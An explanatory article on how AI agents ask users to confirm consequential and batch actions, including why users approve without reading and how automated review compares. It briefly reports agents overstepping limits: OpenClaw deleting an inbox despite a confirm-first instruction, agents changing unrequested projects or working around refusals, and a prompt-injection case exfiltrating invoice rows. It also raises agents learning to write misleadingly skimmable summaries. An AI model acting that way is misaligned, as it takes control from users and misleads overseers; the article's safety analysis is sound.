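# Confirmation prompts for batch and consequential actions by AI agents

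## What a confirmation does and how it can fail

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, not only by writing text. An agent with access to a mailbox, for example, can delete emails as well as suggest which ones to delete. In a confirmation, the agent pauses, states the action it intends to take, and continues only if the user approves. A familiar example is an agent showing the user a draft email and asking whether to send it.

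In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. This pause is meant to let a person review an action that can't be undone before it happens, because agents misread requests and attackers can plant instructions in a web page or an email that the agent then follows (prompt injection).

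### From request to execution

An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user asking an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model plans to transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, choose a category, and submit the expense through the company's system.

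At the last of those steps for one hotel receipt, the model cannot submit the expense by itself. It writes a tool call, which is text that names one operation for software to perform and gives its details, here something like "submit expense, 240 dollars, lodging". The software around the model, known as the harness, contains the model's instructions and guardrails and can hold the call back. One of its rules might require the user's approval for every expense. The confirmation happens after the model has written the call and before any software has run it.

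*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, describes what should happen while an action awaits approval. The system saves the complete call, sends a request to whoever has the authority to approve it, and suspends that line of work. The agent can continue with other parts of the task in the meantime. If the approver agrees, the system reloads the saved call and runs it unchanged, then the result returns to the model and the loop continues. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the reason, which it can pass on to the user.

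Either the harness or the model can start the pause. A harness rule applies whenever a listed operation comes up, but it covers only the operations somebody thought to list. The model's own judgment covers more situations but is less reliable. In Anthropic's example, the expense system flags the hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, even though no rule requires it to ask.

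Agents also ask questions that are not confirmations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified the reasons Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops on its own. In 11% of these stops, it was seeking approval for an action, and in 35% it was offering the user a choice between approaches.

### Consequential actions, long tasks and batches

Confirmations are meant for consequential actions rather than routine ones such as opening a file. Consequential actions affect other people, money, access rights or data and are hard or impossible to undo. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a similar policy for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, based on how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. An agent buying shoes searches for them, goes to the checkout page and pays, and only the payment calls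 for a safeguard.

Software needs a cruder test because it is hard for a program to determine which actions would be difficult to reverse. Under OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, developers can flag an operation, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, as consequential. ChatGPT then always asks before running it and offers no "always allow" button. If the developer sets no flag, ChatGPT treats requests that only fetch data as not consequential and all others as consequential. Microsoft uses the same flag for Copilot and advises developers to set it for any action with side effects in an external system. These tests err on the side of asking. For example, OpenAI's sample code flags changes to a to-do list as consequential, so they require the same confirmation as paying for a hotel room.

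Actions that nobody can reverse seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, typically emails to customers. The figure is a model's estimate, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering. Because it is a share of calls rather than tasks, a long task could still include several irreversible actions. At that average rate, a task with 500 calls would contain about four.

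The amount of work one approval covers varies too. A single action is one tool call with one effect, such as sending an email, and the user may be able to judge it by looking at it. A multi-step task is a chain of different calls in which later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to restructure a login module and then faces dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command and request to another service.

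A batch action, such as archiving 400 messages, puts many operations under one approval. A single decision can reasonably cover them because they are alike, but a mistake in choosing the messages is then repeated 400 times. In an example from the *Operator System Card*, a user asks Operator to delete all emails under the label "GitHub Notifications". Operator replies that it has selected them and is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. The question includes no count or dates, so it would have read the same whether Operator had selected two emails, as in OpenAI's screenshot, or two thousand.

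### Five failures

A confirmation can go wrong at several points along this path:

- The agent does not ask. The user wants a tidier calendar, and the agent cancels a meeting with a client.
- The agent asks too often. It requests permission for each of 30 photos in a folder that the user has just told it to sort.
- The prompt does not show the effect. "Share this folder?" leaves out that anyone on the internet will be able to open it.
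- The user approves without reading. After twenty harmless requests to save a file, the user clicks yes to the twenty-first, which overwrites the only copy of a contract.
- What runs differs from what the user approved. The user agrees to a 50-dollar ticket, the price changes, and the agent pays 80.

The best-known case of an agent acting without asking happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Willison (2026) described a screenshot of the agent running a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a small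 test mailbox, and that her real inbox was too large for the instructions she had used there. Her safeguard was an instruction to the model, and no rule in the harness enforced it. Wang and colleagues point out that when users write their rules in plain language, only the model's own compliance enforces them.

Asking before every action would address the first failure on the list but make the second and fourth worse. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write about the coding tool Cursor that asking too often "creates its own safety problem", because people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. This decline in attention as requests become frequent and routine is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults that make the model annoying and less useful.

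An accurate prompt can also fail to show an action's effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. The violation happened several steps earlier, when the agent put the raw rows in the file, and a prompt about the next step doesn't show that.

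The saved call in *Agent-First Tool API* partly addresses the last failure on the list. It keeps the details of the operation from changing, but what the operation acts on can still change. If a user approves "delete everything in this folder" at noon and the call runs at one o'clock, it will also delete the files that arrived in between.

### Why this is not an ordinary dialog box

An agent's confirmation prompt has to do more than the "Are you sure?" dialogs that computers have shown for decades. Someone who drags a folder to the trash and then sees a dialog gave the command a second ago and knows why, so the dialog only has to catch a slip of the hand.

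An agent asks the user to confirm steps that the agent chose. The user in the expense example asked for help with receipts, and the agent then asks them about opening a shared drive. To answer well, they have to work out why the step came up and whether it serves the task, possibly after an hour of doing something else. They may also be unable to read the step, as when someone asks an agent to free up disk space and it shows them a line of code to approve. Wang and colleagues point out that no user can list every permission in advance, because new sub-goals emerge while an agent works.

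### From early guidance to automated review

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, described this problem before most of the products existed. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The paper recommends that users explicitly authorise decisions too important to delegate. It also notes that users need enough context to understand what an action implies, and that someone with many approvals to get through must make each one quickly. It leaves open the question of how to keep such reviews from becoming a "rubber stamp".

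OpenAI applied the recommendation in Operator, a consumer product released in January 2025. It first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and counted 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two cases in which the agent wrongly removed email labels in bulk. OpenAI then trained the model to ask before finalising actions that "affect the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email. It also had Operator refuse some tasks, including banking transactions.

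Coding agents have since moved away from asking users to approve each action. In early 2026 Claude Code still did so by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most of the requests probably concerned safe commands, as Anthropic concedes, and users may reject a plan because of taste rather than danger, so the gap alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic nonetheless changed the default. Since August 2026 an automated check has reviewed each action in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex also offer automated review. Anthropic still recommends that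 people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Being asked and understanding

Discussions of confirmations often confuse whether the agent asked with whether the user understood what they were approving. OpenAI's headline figure for Operator, called confirmation recall, measures how often the agent asked when it needed to, which was 92% of the time on average across 607 test tasks. It does not measure whether a user, once asked, would notice an error such as a wrong recipient.

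Hossain and colleagues tested the second question with 80 volunteers, who reviewed requests from an agent that asked before every action. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and scored 57% on comprehension. The volunteers were judging invented scenarios rather than their own affairs, and half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most users will see.

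If an agent asks before 92% of harmful actions and its users refuse 45% of those, confirmations stop about 41% of harmful actions (0.92 × 0.45). Asking before every harmful action would raise that only to 45%, so better asking achieves little alone. The two rates come from different tasks and different kinds of harm, so this is only an illustration. OpenAI estimated that safeguards, chiefly confirmations, cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If confirmations accounted for nearly all of that reduction, users would have to catch almost every mistake Operator asked them about, and Hossain and colleagues' reviewers caught a far smaller share.

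## Deciding which actions need a confirmation

Users catch only some of the mistakes that an agent shows them, so a designer has to choose which actions to ask them to confirm. The four most important criteria are how much the user could lose, how easily someone could undo the action, whether it affects other people, and whether the user has already authorised this exact action.

### Four criteria

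The size of the possible loss limits how much good a confirmation can do. OpenAI's system card for Operator describes mistakes ranging from a typo in a sent email to a large transfer to the wrong party. The relevant loss is the harm a mistake would cause, which can be far greater than the price on the screen. If an agent books a $40 train ticket for the wrong day, its user may miss a job interview.

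A mistake does less harm if it can be undone. If an agent moves the wrong file to the trash, the user can restore it in about a minute, unless the agent has also emptied the trash. The same type of action can be easy to undo in one case and hard in another. Putting a label back on one email takes a second, but after a bulk removal like Operator's, the user may have no record of which emails had the label.

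A loss is harder to measure and repair when it affects other people. They never see the confirmation, and they may act on what the agent did before the user can correct it. If an agent cancels a client meeting by mistake, the user can restore the calendar entry in seconds, but the client may have already scheduled someone else for that hour.

A confirmation prompt can be pointless if the user has already authorised the action. A user who has written "pay the $84 electricity bill from my current account" gains little from being asked whether to pay it. But the authorisation has to cover the details that make the action risky. "Sort out my bills" doesn't do this, because it leaves the agent to decide which bills to pay, how much, and from which account.

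In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It listed execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but carries it out wrongly, as a separate risk. Prior authorisation does not prevent these errors. An agent authorised to pay $84 can still enter $840. A program could catch that mistake by comparing the two amounts, without interrupting anyone.

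Only the user can give this authorisation. Under OpenAI's current guidance for developers of agents that operate a computer, what the user typed counts as permission, but text from a web page, PDF or email does not. This applies even if the user pasted the text into the conversation, because an attacker may have written it.

### When the criteria conflict

The criteria often lead to the same decision. Opening a public web page involves nothing that a person would want to review, while sending the user's savings to a new payee risks a large and permanent loss. The decision is harder when an action is risky by one criterion and safe by another.

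An action with a lot at stake may still need a confirmation when it is easy to reverse, but the prompt can be simpler. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), a guide from Amazon's design system, gives the example of an agent that needs approval to deploy a new version of a checkout service. A fault could disrupt every sale, but the prompt includes a note that the user can return to the old version for 24 hours. The user only has to approve or reject the deployment. For an action that nobody can reverse, such as deleting a database, the user also has to type a confirmation phrase.

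By contrast, nobody can take back an email after the recipient has read it, but most emails could do little harm. Operator still had to ask before sending any email, even a thank-you note, presumably because nobody can tell in advance which one will go to the wrong person.

Users also authorise irreversible actions, such as deleting a folder. OpenAI's current guidance always requires an agent to ask for confirmation right before deleting data, sending messages or making financial transactions, even if the user has already requested the action. The agent can upload, move or rename files without asking again if the user's request explicitly allows it.

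That may annoy someone who asked for exactly this deletion. The best reason to ask anyway is that the agent has usually learned something since the request. It may have found 3,000 files in a folder the user remembered as nearly empty, and if it includes that number in the question, the user learns something new. A confirmation that only repeats the request is unnecessary.

### Proceed, confirm, supervise or refuse

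OpenAI's policy for Operator, from January 2025, shows how a developer can turn such criteria into rules. After sorting whole tasks and single steps by severity and reversibility, the company had Operator treat them in four ways:

- It proceeded by itself with low-risk steps, such as searching for shoes.
- It asked for confirmation before consequential steps, including deleting a calendar event.
- It worked only under supervision on certain websites, such as email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused. OpenAI called this "watch mode".
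- It refused some tasks altogether, such as buying or selling stocks. On a synthetic test set, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks that it was supposed to refuse.

Supervision is useful when a designer can't predict which step will do the damage. OpenAI worried that Operator might inadvertently share sensitive information on email sites, which could happen in an ordinary-looking reply. But a user who has to stay on the page loses much of the benefit of delegating the task. If the agent refuses, the user loses even more, because they have to do the whole task themselves, including the parts the agent would have done correctly.

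OpenAI's current developer guidance has a less drastic option for risky but legitimate steps, which is to hand control to the user. For example, the user has to take over for the final step of changing a password or to get past a browser's security warning, but the agent can do everything else. The guidance also lets developers allow an agent to make financial transactions if the user confirms each one, whereas Operator refused banking transactions.

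### From a trained policy to a written one

OpenAI originally trained a single confirmation policy into its computer-using models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company instead trained the model to follow written confirmation policies supplied with its instructions. OpenAI's own policy covers high-risk actions and appears in the system message, which the model reads before the conversation starts. Developers who build on the model can add another policy in the developer message, which ranks below OpenAI's rules and above the user's requests.

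This separates the skill of following a policy from the policy's content. If agents cause problems OpenAI hadn't foreseen, it can edit the policy instead of retraining the model. Developers can also adapt the policy to their product. For instance, a developer who serves law firms could require a confirmation before the agent renames anything in a case folder. The design would also let users set their own stricter policies, though OpenAI did not offer this at launch. GPT-5.4 matched GPT-5.2's scores on OpenAI's test of confirmations, so the flexibility did not measurably reduce reliability.

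Writing the policy down also lets developers test how much it helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often agents caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, in workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Giving the policy to the older GPT-5.6 Sol cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, while for GPT-6 Astra the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A model that already handles such situations well seems to gain little from the policy.

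This flexibility means more work for developers. They have to decide which actions in their own product are consequential, and any they forget to list fall to OpenAI's general policy and the model's judgment. They also have to enforce the policy, and OpenAI advises them to check permissions in their own software before it executes anything. If the model returns several actions at once, the software should stop before the first one that needs approval.

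Confirmations are harder to enforce when the model writes code to operate the computer, which OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra. One script can carry out dozens of actions, so approving the script amounts to approving all of them. The developer has to build the checks into the functions that the script calls. If the user refuses a step, the software has to report to the model which actions have already run, or the model may continue on wrong assumptions about what has been done.

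### Guidance from other developers

Other developers use similar criteria but differ on when to require confirmation. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* states the general principle that people should keep control over how agents pursue their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. Cloudscape varies the prompt by risk. Users choose how long permission lasts for routine tool calls, and only consequential actions need individual decisions.

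Suppose an agent is about to rename a file in the user's cloud storage. Under Microsoft's advice to flag every action with side effects in an external system, the agent would ask for confirmation. Under OpenAI's guidance, the user's original request could be enough. A product that follows Cloudscape could let the user allow all renaming for the rest of the conversation, and few people would call renaming one file a high-stakes decision in Anthropic's sense. If the agent were about to delete the only copy of the file, it would probably ask first under all four approaches. The approaches differ mostly on low-stakes, reversible actions, which come up often but where a wrong choice does little harm each time.

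OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide from mid-2026, advises developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can and pause just before any action that would create a risk outside the system. If the agent asked for confirmation at the start of a task, nobody would know the final price or the exact recipient yet. With sensitive data, the agent needs to pause earlier, before typing it into a form, because a web page can capture what is typed before anyone presses "submit".

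### Weighing the cost of asking

None of this guidance puts a price on the interruption. A simple rule can do so. It is the author's illustration, not any developer's policy. The agent should ask when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is unwanted, L is the loss that nobody can undo, d is the chance that the user notices the problem at the prompt, and c is the cost of the interruption.

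Without a confirmation, the average loss per action is p × L. With one, the user stops a share d of the unwanted actions, which reduces the average loss by p × L × d, but each confirmation also puts a burden of c on the user.

Suppose an agent is about to buy a non-refundable $200 plane ticket, and there is a 2% chance that it has picked the wrong one. If the user would notice a wrong ticket half of the time, the confirmation is worth 0.02 × $200 × 0.5 = $2.00. Reading it takes 18 seconds, which costs $0.30 if the user's time is worth $60 an hour, so the agent should ask. If the user has stopped reading confirmations and would notice only 5% of wrong tickets, the confirmation is worth $0.20, which is less than it costs. It breaks even when the user would notice 7.5% of wrong tickets, or about one in 13.

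A d of one half is close to the 45% refusal rate in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Because d tends to fall as requests become routine, each extra confirmation also makes later ones less valuable. The $0.30 does not include this loss in value.

The other criteria enter through p and L. Each row of this table after the first changes one assumption about the ticket:

| Situation | p | L | d | Value of asking | Ask if it costs $0.30? |
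|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket | 2% | $200 | 0.5 | $2.00 | Yes |
| The user approves almost without reading | 2% | $200 | 0.05 | $0.20 | No |
| The user can cancel for a $10 fee | 2% | $10 | 0.5 | $0.10 | No |
| The agent is also buying for three friends | 2% | $800 | 0.5 | $8.00 | Yes |
| The user has named the flight and the price | 0.2% | $200 | 0.5 | $0.20 | No |

An action that doesn't warrant a confirmation may still be unsafe. With the user who barely reads the prompts, wrong tickets cost an average of $4.00 per purchase without a confirmation and $3.80 with one. Both losses are too high, so the designer needs a different safeguard, such as a spending limit, an automated check or a restriction to refundable tickets.

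The rule also works poorly for rare but very large losses. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that a clean-up deletes a family's only photographs, which the family values at $20,000. The confirmation is then worth $0.10, so by the rule the agent shouldn't ask, even though most people would want it to.

No one knows p precisely, either. An agent that has misunderstood a task tends to think that its next step is fine, so its own estimate of p is worst when it matters most. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can also aim for actions that the agent considers harmless. These are good reasons to keep a fixed list of actions that always need a confirmation, and to weigh tradeoffs only for the rest.

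### Undo, delays and drafts

A confirmation interrupts the user every time, whereas undo takes their time only when the agent was wrong. Suppose an agent files documents into folders and puts 2% of them in the wrong place. If finding and moving a misplaced document takes five minutes, worth $5, mistakes cost an average of $0.10 per document filed, a third of the cost of asking about each one. With undo, the user can also judge the actual result instead of imagining it from a description.

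Undo works best for frequent actions whose effects the user will see, in software that keeps old versions. The equivalent for messages is a delayed send, which gives the user time to cancel. Thirty seconds is enough for a person who presses "send" and then spots a typo, but messages sent by an agent need a longer delay because the user may be asleep or not watching.

When an agent drafts a message and leaves it for the user to send, the user has no deadline to respond and the agent can continue with other work. The user also reads the message itself rather than a summary of it. An agent can combine a draft with a confirmation prompt, as in one of OpenAI's examples for Operator, where it drafts an email requesting a password reset and then asks whether to send it. Drafts don't suit urgent messages, which may sit unsent for hours.

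Undo can't reverse effects outside the system. A user can withdraw a shared link but can't retrieve copies other people have made. Undo also fails if nobody notices the mistake in time. Operator's wrongly dated medication reminder would have taken seconds to correct, but a user who trusted it could have missed a dose.

Agents are also unreliable at undoing their own work. OpenAI tested whether coding agents could reverse their changes after a long task while leaving the user's edits alone. GPT-5.4 reversed its changes perfectly in only 18% of cases and preserved the user's work in 53%. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex were 1% and 8%. These were deliberately difficult cases, and newer models may do better. It is safer to have the software save a copy before the agent starts, because restoring it doesn't depend on the agent tracking what it changed. However, restoring the copy also discards any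 changes the user has made since.

### How software practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people who work with coding agents make these decisions. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and social media. They described their own behaviour, so the figures show what they believe they do.

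The survey respondents' answers fit the four criteria fairly well. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing if the access had clear limits. About 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67% were less willing to approve a request that didn't match the task.

In the survey, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email and other personal information, but only 23% ruled out letting it delete data. The survey did not cover their reasons, but reversibility may explain part of the gap. Programmers usually have backups and a history of their code, which can't undo the leak of a password.

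The interviews support this reading. One participant, whose agent had once asked to delete the entire C drive, relied on backups and the version-control system Git to recover from mistakes. This participant questioned the agent about deletion requests and preferred to do justified deletions by hand. Salerno and colleagues argue that deleting something the user can easily restore is very different from permanently changing a system. They advise developers to show in the prompt whether and how the user can reverse the action, and to reserve stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for actions that are hard to recover from. They did not test such prompts, so it is unclear how much this information would change what people approve.

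Several participants had also seen an agent exceed its task without exceeding its permissions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. After another participant refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the participant couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to say how far a refusal extends. An agent told "don't read my password file" could still get the password elsewhere, so a user who wants to prevent that could say "don't attempt anything that needs my password" instead.

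## Why people approve without reading, and what helps

One cause of approval fatigue is habituation, in which people respond less to something as it recurs, as when they stop hearing a ticking clock. Researchers documented habituation to security warnings and consent dialogs years before AI agents began asking for approval.

### How attention fades

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual explanation for why people become habituated to repeated warnings. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. The next time a warning appears, their brain automatically compares it with the model, and if the two match, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. A user can therefore approve a prompt because they recognise it, without reading it.

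People can get used to warnings very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure people's brain activity as they looked at security warnings. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes their finding that activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure. In a related fMRI study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness. If so, telling users to pay more attention probably won't help much. However, the drop in activity doesn't show whether people make worse decisions, since a familiar image may just take less effort to process.

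The effect is stronger when prompts look alike. Böhme and Köpsell, in *Trained to accept?* (2010), showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly users accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those before. This suggests people carry habits from one product to another, so a new agent's first prompt may already look familiar.

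Changes are also hard to spot when prompts look alike. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A coding agent's prompts usually have the same layout and buttons, and a harmless request may differ from a disastrous one by a few characters of code.

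Dangerous requests are also rare, so approving without reading rarely causes harm. If one request in 200 should be refused, a user who approves all of them is right 99.5% of the time and may go weeks without any sign that this is a bad habit.

A user who spends 18 seconds on each request would need an hour to read 200 requests and find the single bad one. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

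Sometimes reading the prompt isn't enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains, so the user would have to open the script to judge it. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and some of those users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

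### Evidence from browser and app warnings

People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during normal browsing. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites and about a quarter of Chrome's, but 33% of Firefox's SSL warnings and 70% of Chrome's. Browsers show an SSL warning when they can't verify a website's identity, often because its owner has made a harmless configuration mistake, whereas the warnings about malicious sites were almost always correct.

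False alarms probably explain part of this pattern, but not why Chrome's rate for SSL warnings was double Firefox's. One difference was that Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. In an example from Akhawe and Felt, a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times clicks through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same choices about the same sites. A high click-through rate can therefore mean that the software repeats a question the user has already answered.

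The timing data point more directly to inattention. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who left the site. Users also clicked through the most common type of error fastest and most often. Technical skill didn't seem to help. Linux users, whom the researchers assumed to be more technical, clicked through 59% of Firefox's SSL warnings, compared with 33% for Windows users. They may have been better at recognising false alarms, or more confident.

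Vance and colleagues tested how habituation affects decisions over a longer period. They built an app store for Android phones and had 102 students install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store showed which permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had required them to pass a quiz on these rules. Among students who always saw the same warning design, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end.

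In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of rejection (the chance of rejecting the app divided by the chance of accepting it) by about 2.7%. The average student saw about 71 warnings, enough to cut the odds to about a seventh of their starting value.

These students knew exactly what to look for, saw only about five warnings a day, and found a risky permission in more than a third of them. Someone using a coding agent may see five prompts in a few minutes, nearly all of them harmless, so their attention could fade even faster.

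### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. By August 2026, Anthropic put that figure at 97% and the acceptance rate for plans at 61%.

Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. Sixty-two percent had used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

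Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even when a tester approved one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

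| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

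### Why the approval rate proves little

A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that people approve without reading. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, and Anthropic argues that this suggests many of them are clicking reflexively. That may be true, but if 0.5% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve even more, 99.5%. Out of 1,000 requests, Claude Code's users would refuse 30 when only five deserved it, and those 30 could include all five bad requests or none of them.

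A rising approval rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about everything.

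Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality and can't rule out that the agents improved. The drop in comments is consistent with both explanations, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on.

Treating approval as a sign of success could also make the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents trained on approvals from tired users may learn to write confident, oversimplified summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then approve even more, and the higher approval rate would look like progress.

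### How much the planted command shows

The experiment with testers is stronger evidence because any approval of the command was known to be a mistake. With 1,053 testers, chance is also unlikely to have moved the result by more than about two percentage points. But the result may not apply to ordinary users, for several reasons.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Earlier research suggests this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study of warnings on a bank's website in which 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Developers protecting their own work would probably block more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

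The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. This could have made them more careful in general, or made them hurry through the prompts to do well on the coding task.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%, so how often the classifier blocks harmless actions also matters. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it wasn't scoring well just by blocking a lot. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, compared with 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that switching to the classifier would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

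None of these limits comes close to explaining the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they make it hard to estimate how often real users would miss a dangerous command.

The decline during sessions is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

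Even taken at face value, the decline explains only a small part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Some may have brought habits from their daily work, where many coding tools show similar prompts. Others may not have understood the command or may have trusted the test environment to be safe. Only keeping users as attentive as they were at the start would not prevent most of these mistakes.

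Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

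Two outside firms tested how well auto mode resists attacks. With Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to manipulate Claude models through planted instructions and never succeeded in auto mode. Even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of its attacks worked, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Neither test involved human reviewers.

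Developers describe their own habits more favourably. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. This works only if users read enough of each request to recognise which kind it is, and the testers' results suggest that many don't.

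### Showing fewer prompts

The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt recommended that designers limit the number of warnings, as CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reported. Agent designers can do this by replacing prompts with plan approval, standing rules or automated review.

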